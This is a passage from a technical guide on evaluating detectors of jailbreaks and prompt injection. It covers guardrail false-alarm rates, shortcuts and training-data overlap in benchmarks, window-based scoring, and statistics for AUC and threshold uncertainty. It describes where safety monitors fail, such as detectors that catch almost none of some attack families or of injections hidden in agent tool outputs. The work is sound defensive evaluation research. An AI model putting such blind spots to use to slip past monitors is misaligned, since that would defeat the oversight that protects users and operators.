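|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

Prompt Guard flagged every prompt, so it couldn't separate harmful from benign. In the same study's tests on attack prompts, it caught more than 95% in nearly every case, and Xin and colleagues describe it as effective at blocking them. It caught so many because it flags almost any prompt, which only tests with benign prompts can reveal. GradSafe's FPR of 12% is less certain, because a chart in the paper implies about 2%.

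Pairing prompts by topic makes them harder to label correctly. One "benign" prompt that detectors flagged asks how to remotely access a cash machine, and a careful reviewer might have flagged it too. If some benign labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will appear to raise false alarms, so evaluators should check the labels of the benign prompts that detectors flag most often.

To make the benign conversations in its guardrails benchmark, OpenAI took single prompts that their source dataset labelled as neither adversarial nor harmful, and had its GPT-4.1 model expand each one into a five-turn dialogue. The attacks came from three existing collections. On a random sample of 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, GPT-4.1 as a detector had an AUC of 0.999 and caught all the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

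This result shows that GPT-4.1 can separate those attacks from those dialogues, but not which differences it relies on. The two groups differ in subject, author and whether they contain manipulation, and the selection process didn't ensure that any benign dialogue resembled an attack. GPT-4.1 also wrote the benign dialogues, which could make them easier for it to recognise, but OpenAI doesn't report testing this. However, the benchmark wasn't easy for the default detector, GPT-4.1-mini, which had an AUC of 0.928 but caught none of the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

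The format of benign inputs matters as well as their subject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection on the text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. To get outputs that were certainly benign, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password update.

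The field names and punctuation that tools add to their data caused part of the problem. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's FPR on them fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in its TPR. Testing PIGuard only on prose would have missed this problem, and cleaning up the tool outputs first would have underestimated it.

### Shortcuts in the test data

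A shortcut is a difference between the test's attacks and its benign inputs that makes them easy to separate but won't exist when the detector is in use. Luo and colleagues deliberately created one by encoding prompts so that the text looked scrambled. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their score had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because the score had been detecting the encoding rather than the harm.

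Luo and colleagues confirmed this without a language model, by measuring how evenly each prompt used different characters. This statistic had an AUC of at least 0.997 when only the harmful prompts were encoded, but 0.513 on prompts without encoding. Evaluators can run similar checks on any test set by trying to separate the classes with length, punctuation or other features unrelated to harm.

Length was the shortcut in *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a study of longer conversations. A language model attacked four target models, including a copy of itself, in 7,525 conversations of up to eight turns. The study represented each message as a point in a mathematical space, where similar messages lie close together, and measured the path each conversation took through it. Two simple classifiers used these measurements to separate successful attacks from failed ones, with an AUC of 0.991.

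Nearly all of this came from the number of turns. A failed attack always ran for eight turns, while a successful one stopped as soon as it worked, after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' inputs left the AUC at 0.991, because path length increases with the number of turns and so carries the same information. A detector in live use couldn't rely on this, since a conversation's final number of turns isn't known until it ends.

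To control for length, Ozmen and Majumdar discarded conversations shorter than six turns and cut the rest to their first six. The AUC fell from 0.991 to between 0.65 and 0.70. This fall doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the control also removed the attacks that succeeded quickly. Of the 2,926 conversations that remained, 21.9% were successful attacks, or about 640 of the original 5,240.

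Even with this control, the method may partly be detecting the model's harmful reply, because an attack that succeeded on the sixth turn still includes that reply and a failed attack cut at the same point does not. The AUC was 0.61 when the method used only the first two turns. This is better evidence of an early warning sign, but the sign is weak, and the result applies only to attacks that lasted at least six turns. The study had no benign conversations, so none of its AUCs measures how well the method separates attackers from ordinary users.

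### Overlap with the training data

If test prompts also appear in a detector's training data, the test result partly measures memorization. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because prompts from the same source share topics, templates and formatting. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Max Fomin that found training and testing on the same sources overstated the AUC of safety detectors by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Evaluators can instead hold out an entire source or attack family from training and test on it, or train on older attacks and test on newer ones.

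Liu's tests show how far results can vary between sources. Besides the two agent benchmarks, they include BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code. For AgentDojo, Liu used one set of three attack templates and another set of five. This table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for some of the detectors:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo, first templates | AgentDojo, other templates | τ-bench |
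|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% |

Changing the templates within AgentDojo changed each detector's TPR by at most about ten percentage points, while changing the benchmark could change it by more than 90. Liu compared detector rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false alarms agreed much better across the agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67.

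PIGuard's training data helps to explain its result. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in the published data, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half but none of the attacks in its test half. PIGuard's TPR fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when the test was restricted to the test half, because the unseen attacks were placed in the same kinds of emails and tables as those in the training data.

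PIGuard was no better at catching attack instructions that had appeared in its training data. That data also contained 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu placed in the τ-bench outputs, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with one of these 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs with one of the others. Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, although its training data had no known overlap with any of the tests. Its developers had trained it on other attacks placed in documents and tool outputs. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The evidence for this comes mainly from two detectors, since most developers don't publish their training data, and Liu's search for overlap could find only exact copies.

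An operator can reduce the problem by building test inputs from the application's own data. Liu's method does this. It runs the same tool calls with and without an attack in the data and labels an output as an attack only if the output changes, which makes the labels reliable.

### Turns, windows and whole conversations

A detector may score a turn, a short window of text or a whole conversation, and the error rates for these units are not comparable. Detectors commonly score a long text by taking the highest score among many windows, so that averaging doesn't hide a short attack. The detector then flags the text if any window reaches the threshold.

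Each window is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a benign window has a probability p of a false alarm and the N windows are independent, the probability that none of them raises one is (1 − p)^N. The FPR for the whole text is therefore:

FPR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a detector that reads overlapping windows of 15 words. A document of about 2,000 words has 402 windows, so with p = 1% the FPR is 98%.

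Windows in real conversations are seldom independent. A conversation about chemistry may have many turns that resemble an attack, while one about gardening has none. If the detector always gave every window in a text the same decision, the FPR for the text would be p. Positive dependence usually puts the FPR between p and the value for independent windows. The FPR can exceed that value if one false alarm makes others in the same text less likely, but it can never exceed N × p. For ten windows with p = 1%, the possible range is 1% to 10%, and independence gives 9.6%.

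Szczepaniak and colleagues tested 500 benign documents of each length at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and their results show the effect of dependence. The fourth column below shows the formula's results, with p chosen so that the formula gives the measured FPR of 3.3% for the shortest documents.

| Words | Windows in a benign document | Measured FPR | FPR if windows were independent | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
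| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 99.9% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 0.9978 |

The 18 windows of a 100-word document produced as many false alarms as about 11 independent windows would. Dependence between windows therefore reduced false alarms, but not enough to keep the threshold usable for long documents. The AUC hardly changed, because each test compared attacks and benign documents of similar length, and the highest scores rose with length for both.

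Liu's results show the same thing for AI agents, where one false alarm can stop a whole task. The 97 AgentDojo tasks had 339 benign outputs, an average of 3.5 each. Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of the outputs, which affected 53.6% of the tasks. The formula would give 74% if alarms were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs, but this is only a rough comparison because tasks vary in length. ProtectAI v1 flagged only 12 outputs (3.5%), but each false alarm stopped a different task, so 12.4% of the tasks were affected.

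An evaluator can take the highest window score from each benign conversation and set the threshold on those scores, without assuming anything about how the windows depend on each other. The conversations need realistic lengths, because a threshold set on short conversations will produce too many false alarms on long ones.

Scoring each conversation by its highest-scoring turn can also inflate the AUC when attacks are longer than benign conversations. Suppose that a detector gives every turn a random score, and that attacks have eight turns while benign conversations have two. When one attack is compared with one benign conversation, the highest of their ten scores is equally likely to come from any turn, so it comes from the attack with probability 8/10. The AUC is therefore 0.8, even though the scores are unrelated to harm. Matching the lengths of attacks and benign conversations would lower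 it to 0.5.

### Pooling attack families

When several attack families share the same benign inputs, the pooled AUC is the average of the families' AUCs, weighted by the number of attacks in each. The pooled TPR is the same kind of average. A common family can therefore hide complete failure on a rare one. In this constructed example, a test set has 980 attacks from a common family and 20 from a rare one, and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%:

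| | Detector A: AUC | Detector A: TPR | Detector B: AUC | Detector B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common family (980) | 0.99 | 95% | 0.97 | 90% |
| Rare family (20) | 0.50 | 0% | 0.95 | 80% |
| Pooled | 0.98 | 93.1% | 0.97 | 89.8% |

Detector A scores better on both pooled measures, but it misses every attack in the rare family and ranks them no better than chance. Attackers can choose their method, so once they learn that the rare family gets past Detector A, it won't stay rare. The number of examples from that family in the test set doesn't predict how often attackers will use it.

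Giving each family equal weight would favour Detector B, with an average TPR of 85% against 47.5%. But that average depends on how the evaluator divides attacks into families. Splitting one method into three versions triples its weight. For example, three of the twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested were versions of PAP. Reporting each family separately, with its number of prompts, avoids both problems, although a family with only 20 prompts will still give an imprecise result.

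OpenAI's benchmark has a similar imbalance. One collection supplies 14,000 of its 18,673 attacks, and the smallest supplies 537, or 2.9%. A detector that missed every attack from the smallest collection could still have a TPR of 97%. GPT-4.1 caught every attack at an FPR of 1%, so it can't have had this problem, but pooled results for a weaker detector could hide such a failure.

Liu's results for BIPIA show that such gaps occur in practice. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that try to change how an agent answers the user's question, but only 16% of one kind of attack in code. Attacks that ask the agent to do an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them, but the next best detector caught 39% and the rest at most 20%.

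The AUC also depends on the mix of benign inputs when different kinds are pooled. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.99 against ordinary prompts and 0.80 against safe prompts on dangerous subjects. If 5% of the benign test inputs are safe prompts on dangerous subjects, the pooled AUC is 0.98, and if half of them are, it is 0.895. An evaluator can get either figure from the same detector by changing the mix, so reporting the two AUCs separately is more informative.

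## Uncertainty of the area under the curve on small test sets

A detector will usually have different AUCs on two test sets drawn from the same sources, because each set contains a different random sample of attacks and benign inputs. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation that the AUC would have over many test sets of the same size and kind. If those AUCs are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured AUC.

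### Pairs and independent items

A test with 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs gives 2,500 pairs of one attack and one benign input. If these pairs were independent trials, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,500) = 0.006. But each input appears in 50 pairs, so a single attack with an unusually low score can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order. The test has only 100 independent inputs, and its standard error is about 0.032, roughly five times as large. About 87 independent pairs would give the same precision.

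Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for the shared inputs. For an AUC of A, with m attacks and n benign inputs, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ is the probability that two random attacks both score higher than one random benign input. Q₂ is the probability that one random attack scores higher than two random benign inputs. An evaluator who has the scores can count both. For planning a test, Hanley and McNeil suggest approximations that need only the expected AUC:

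Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

With an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.8182 and Q₂ is 0.8526. For 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs:

SE² = (0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426) / 2,500 = 0.00103

For an AUC of 0.90 measured on 50 harmful and 50 harmless conversations, the standard error is 0.032 and the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.96. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.010 and the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.92. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many conversations.

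The approximations assume that scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that, with equal numbers in each class, other distributions gave similar standard errors, usually slightly smaller. The assumption matters more when the class sizes differ, which is common because benign inputs are easier to collect than attacks. Under the exponential model, increasing the benign inputs from 50 to 5,000 while keeping 50 attacks lowers the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.029. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.021. Blume warns in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve* (2009) that planned sample sizes are very sensitive to such assumptions, and that reliable estimates are hard to find before a study begins.

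### The power to detect a drop

Suppose a detector's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the operator measures it before and after on separate samples of 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs. The standard errors are 0.0321 and 0.0391. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.0321² + 0.0391²) = 0.051

The standard error of the measured drop is about as large as the true drop of 0.05. If the operator measured a drop of 0.05, its 95% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.15, so the detector might have become slightly better or much worse. A measured drop would have to be at least 0.083 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the test would detect the true drop only about a quarter of the time.

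Hanley and McNeil calculated how many inputs such a test needs to detect a change 80% of the time:

| Change in AUC | Attacks needed in each sample | Benign inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 463 | 463 |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 350 | 350 |
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 228 | 228 |
| 0.90 to 0.75 | 58 | 58 |

Detecting a drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.85 takes 1,400 inputs across the two samples. Samples of about 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs each can reliably show only a drop of roughly 0.15. Finding no significant drop in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the detector still works as well as before.

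### DeLong's method

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced a method that estimates the standard error of the AUC from the scores without assuming a distribution for them. The method gives each attack the share of benign inputs that score lower and each benign input the share of attacks that score higher, counting ties as half.

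The table below gives these shares for the ten-score detector and for an updated version whose only change is to lower one benign input's score from 0.80 to 0.65.

| Input and original score | Share, original | Share, updated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Attack, 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Attack, 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Attack, 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attack, 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
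| Benign, 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benign, 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Benign, 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Benign, 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Benign, 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The original detector's five attack shares average 0.84, which is its AUC, and so do its five benign shares. The next step is to calculate the sample variance of each group, which is 0.028 for the attacks and 0.068 for the benign inputs. Dividing each variance by the number of inputs in its group and adding the results gives:

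SE² = 0.028 / 5 + 0.068 / 5 = 0.0192

The standard error is 0.139, close to the 0.135 from Hanley and McNeil's approximations. Ten inputs are far too few for a useful interval, but the steps are the same for a test of any size.

### Two detectors on the same inputs

When two detectors score the same inputs, their AUCs tend to be too high or too low together. For example, a test set with unusually easy attacks raises both AUCs. Much of this shared error cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other, so the estimated difference is more precise than the formula for independent samples implies. According to MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, ignoring the correlation inflates the standard error of the difference, so real differences are harder to detect.

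DeLong's method handles this by applying the same steps to the last column of the table. The differences average 0.04 among the attacks and 0.04 among the benign inputs, which is the gain in AUC from 0.84 to 0.88. Their sample variance is 0.008 in each group, so:

SE² = 0.008 / 5 + 0.008 / 5 = 0.0032

The standard error of the gain is 0.057. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give 0.179, about three times as much.

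If an evaluator knows the correlation r between the two AUCs, but not the individual scores, the formula is:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Hanley and McNeil showed how to estimate this correlation in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), assuming normal distributions. The operator in the previous example could rescore the original 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs instead of collecting new ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.051 to 0.023. The interval for a measured drop of 0.05 would run from about 0.004 to 0.096, and the chance of detecting a true drop of that size would rise from about 26% to 69%. But with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.036 and the interval would still include zero.

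Pairing matters even on large test sets if the change is small. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updating a language model affects an activation probe. In the largest change in their main comparison, AUC fell by 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts. The standard error of that difference would be 0.0066 by the formula for independent samples, which is larger than the change. They scored the same prompts before and after each update and used a paired method.

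### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. A version that keeps the number of attacks and benign inputs fixed is called stratified, and it works as follows:

1. From the m attacks, draw m at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw n of the n benign inputs in the same way.
3. Calculate the AUC of the resulting test set.
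4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the AUCs.
5. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the limits of the 95% interval.

To compare two detectors, the evaluator keeps their scores for each input together, calculates both AUCs on each newly drawn test set, and records the difference. Shire and Kim did this 5,000 times for each change in AUC. Drawing separate inputs for each detector would lose the pairing between their scores on the same input.

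The bootstrap also works for measures that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as the partial AUC. But it only resamples scores already in the test set, so if none of 50 attacks scores very low, no resampled test set will contain one that does.

### Perfect and near-perfect results

If every attack scores higher than every benign input, the measured AUC is 1, and the usual methods estimate no uncertainty even though the true AUC may be below 1. All the shares in DeLong's method are 1, so the estimated variance is zero. Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives zero. Every bootstrap test set has an AUC of 1, so the bootstrap interval has no width.

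Statistical software can report such results without an obvious warning. Marchenko (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, answered a Stata user who had an AUC of 1.0000 from 109 cases. Stata had printed a standard error of 0.0000 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.00023 to 0.05006, which doesn't contain the estimate.

When a detector scores every attack above every benign input, a simple calculation gives a lower limit on its true AUC. We can match each of 50 attacks with a different benign input, without looking at the scores. The 50 pairs have no inputs in common, so they are independent if the inputs are. If the true AUC were A, all 50 pairs would be in the right order with probability A⁵⁰. That probability is 5% when A is 0.942, so 0.942 is a one-sided 95% lower limit. With 20 attacks and 20 benign inputs, the limit is 0.861. These limits are conservative because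 the calculation ignores all the other pairs.

Intervals can also fail when the AUC is merely close to 1. With 50 examples of each class and an AUC of 0.98, the standard error is 0.014 and the usual interval runs from 0.952 to 1.008, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil found that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval fits poorly. One solution is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, ln(A / (1 − A)), and convert its limits back, which gives 0.921 to 0.995 in this example.

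The choice of method can also matter for less extreme results. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* compares nine kinds of 95% interval on one dataset. The narrowest ran from 0.795 to 0.909 and the widest from 0.787 to 0.936.

### Advice for language-model evaluations

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger population. On that basis, it recommends reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how large a difference the test can detect. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time.

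Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that evaluations need error bars but object to using Miller's standard method on small tests. That method relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. In simulated tests where the true accuracy was known, the method's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which adjust for small samples, or Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the accuracy.

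Miller's advice on pairing, related questions and planning applies to the AUC, but his formulas for accuracy don't. They require one independent result per question, whereas the AUC compares inputs with each other. Wilson intervals suit the TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold, since these are simple proportions. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test intervals for the AUC. The closest metric they tested was F1, which also isn't a simple average, and its bootstrap intervals were again too narrow on small tests. A bootstrap interval for an AUC from a few dozen attacks may therefore understate the uncertainty.

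A prompted language model may give the same input a different score each time. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, which makes a measured accuracy more precise without changing what it measures. But averaging a detector's scores before calculating the AUC can raise the AUC itself, because averaged scores usually rank inputs better than single ones. If the operator will score each conversation only once, the evaluator should instead calculate a separate AUC for each run and average the AUCs.

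### Paraphrases, templates and turns

All the methods above assume that the attacks are independent of each other and that the benign inputs are too. Paraphrases of one request are not independent, because a detector that misses one will probably miss others. Turns from one conversation have the same problem.

Miller measured the effect on three existing tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%, so the number of groups alone doesn't determine the effect.

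For groups of equal size, the effective number of independent items is:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of items, k is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. For the AUC, ρ is the correlation between the shares that DeLong's method assigns to those items.

Liu's test on τ-bench contained 584 outputs with an attack, but these came from only 62 attack instructions, an average of 9.4 outputs for each. Liu doesn't report the correlation. This table shows what several values would mean for a detector with an AUC of 0.90, using the test's 1,533 benign outputs:

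| Correlation within an instruction | Effective number of attacks | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 584 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 317 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 62 | 0.026 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 584 outputs carry as much information as 584 / (1 + 8.4 × 0.5) ≈ 112 independent attacks, and the standard error more than doubles. The true standard error could be even higher, because many of the benign outputs also came from the same tasks.

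Liu computed bootstrap intervals for detection rates by resampling individual outputs, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The same problem affects Liu's finding that PIGuard was no better at catching instructions from its training data than unseen ones. The outputs with unseen instructions included only nine distinct instructions, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate advantage for familiar instructions.

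The remedy is to resample whole groups. In the bootstrap, the evaluator draws requests with replacement and includes every paraphrase of each one. For a test of individual turns, the evaluator draws conversations and includes all their turns. If each harmful prompt has a benign counterpart on the same topic, the pair should stay together. DeLong's method can also be adapted to groups by applying Miller's formula to the shares.

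These methods need a reasonable number of groups. One of Liu's AgentDojo tests had 432 outputs with an attack but only three attack templates. Drawing three templates with replacement can produce only ten combinations, which is too few for a meaningful interval. Reporting each template separately would be more useful. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for groups still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable.

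Results from several language models can be related in the same way. Shire and Kim pooled some results over seven to nine updates, but several of those updates involved the same model. They warn that the pooled 95% intervals may not contain the true value 95% of the time.

### The best of many results

Researchers often try many detectors, layers or training runs and report the best. Even if they are all equally good, the highest measured AUC will be above the true value, because picking the best result favours lucky ones. This table shows the expected highest AUC when every candidate has a true AUC of 0.90 and the test has 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs. The figures are approximate because they assume normally distributed errors.

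| Number of candidates | Highest AUC, independent errors | Highest AUC, errors with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Testing every candidate on the same inputs makes their errors similar, which reduces the upward bias from choosing the one with the highest AUC but doesn't remove it. An ordinary confidence interval around the chosen candidate's AUC doesn't account for this bias.

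The solution is to choose on one set of data and measure on another. Shire and Kim tried eight training settings on every second layer of each model, which for one model meant 136 combinations. They chose the combination with the highest AUC on prompts held out from training, averaged over five training runs, and then measured its AUC on separate test prompts. Later in the study, they also kept near-identical prompts in the same set, so that a prompt used to choose the layer couldn't reappear in the test with a few words changed. If runs differ only in their random settings, the average and spread of their AUCs are more informative than the best AUC.

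Selection affects comparisons between attack families too. If a detector had a true AUC of 0.90 on each of twelve families, with a standard error of 0.032 and independent errors, the expected highest result would be 0.95 and the expected lowest 0.85. A report that highlights the worst family may therefore exaggerate the detector's weakness there. The evaluator can check for this by testing that family again on new prompts.

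Making many comparisons also produces false discoveries. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of finding at least one significant difference when none exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for such analyses, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in one public ranking were not significant after correction. Repeated tests of one detector over time need similar care.

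### Attacks outside the test population

A confidence interval describes how much the result might change with another sample from the same population. It doesn't account for kinds of attack missing from that population, and collecting more of the same prompts doesn't fix this.

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the 2,435 attacks in Liu's BIPIA test at an FPR of 1%. Treating them as independent gives an interval of about one percentage point either side. Allowing for groups of related attacks would widen the interval, but not nearly enough to include the 2.1% that PIGuard caught on AgentDojo at the same FPR. Liu also warns that the tests used fixed attacks from public benchmarks, and that attacks adapted to a particular detector would lower its detection rate further.

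An evaluator can resample whole attack families to show how much the average AUC depends on which families the test includes. Resampling still assumes that future families will resemble past ones, but attackers have a reason to look for one that doesn't. If Tehabsim and colleagues had left SAA out of their tests on Llama-3, HiddenDetect's average AUC would have been 0.64, and an interval around that average would not have indicated that the AUC for SAA was 0.090.

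## How many benign conversations a threshold needs

The AUC uses every score in a test, but the FPR depends on the few benign inputs that reach the threshold. With 100 benign inputs, the measured FPR can only change in steps of 1%, so the test can't support a claim that the FPR is 0.1%. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would flag none of the 100 inputs about 90% of the time, but a detector with an FPR of 1% would also flag none of them about 37% of the time.

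When the sample of benign conversations is small, the measured FPR of a fixed threshold can differ from its true FPR. A threshold chosen from such a sample to meet a target FPR can also have a true FPR that differs from the target.

### Intervals for a measured rate

At a fixed threshold, the number of false alarms among n independent benign inputs follows a binomial distribution. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains the true false-alarm rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. After k false alarms, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

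The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs only a short formula. With a measured rate of p and z = 1.96, it is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when the rate is close to 0 or 1, which is why *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for the false-alarm rates of its watermark detectors.

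| False alarms | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Wald interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more. The Wilson interval is usually narrower and contains it about 95% of the time on average. Both are too narrow if the benign inputs come in related groups, such as turns from the same conversation.

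### The rule of three

If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign inputs, the highest plausible FPR is easy to calculate. A detector with a true FPR of p would pass all n inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper limit = 3 / n

With 300 benign inputs and no false alarms, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 1%. The exact two-sided interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7 / n for n inputs, because it leaves only 2.5% above that limit. *MEMSAD* (2026), which tests a detector of tampering with an AI agent's stored memory, gives a two-sided interval of 0% to 0.4% for 1,000 benign inputs.

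Any false alarm raises the number of inputs needed. This table shows roughly how many benign inputs a test needs to support a claim about the FPR with 95% confidence:

| Claim | No false alarms allowed | Up to 5 allowed | Up to 12 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR at most 1% | 300 | 1,050 | 1,940 |
| FPR at most 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,500 | 19,400 |
| FPR at most 0.01% | 30,000 | 105,000 | 194,000 |
| Chance of passing if the true FPR is half the limit | 22% | 57% | 82% |

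The smallest test, which allows no false alarms on 300 inputs, is hard to pass even for a detector that meets the 1% limit. A detector with an FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. The evaluator should choose the size of the test in advance, because adding inputs until the result looks good makes the 95% confidence level wrong.

Even the largest of these tests may need little labelling if the conversations come from live traffic with few attacks, because reviewers only need to read the flagged ones. At an FPR of 0.01%, 194,000 conversations would produce about 19 false alarms.

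### Setting the threshold from a sample

Suppose an operator scores 1,000 benign conversations and puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The detector flags exactly 1% of the sample, but its FPR on all benign traffic depends on which conversations the sample happened to include.

The size of this error doesn't depend on the detector. Replace each benign score with the share of all benign traffic that scores at least as high. If the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, each of these shares is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold's true FPR is therefore the tenth-smallest of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. It exceeds p only if fewer than ten of the numbers are below p:

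P(true FPR > p) = P(at most 9 successes in 1,000 trials with probability p)

This gives a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. For a threshold at the r-th highest of n benign scores, it is:

true FPR ~ Beta(r, n + 1 − r)

The true FPR at the operator's threshold follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 1.0%. It lies between 0.48% and 1.70% in 95% of cases and exceeds the 1% target in about 46%.

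Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, derived the same distribution for a detector that checks whether an image came from an approved generator. The two rows for 0.5% and 0.1% targets in this table are their results:

| Benign scores | Target FPR | Threshold | 95% range of true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th-highest | 0.48% to 1.70% |
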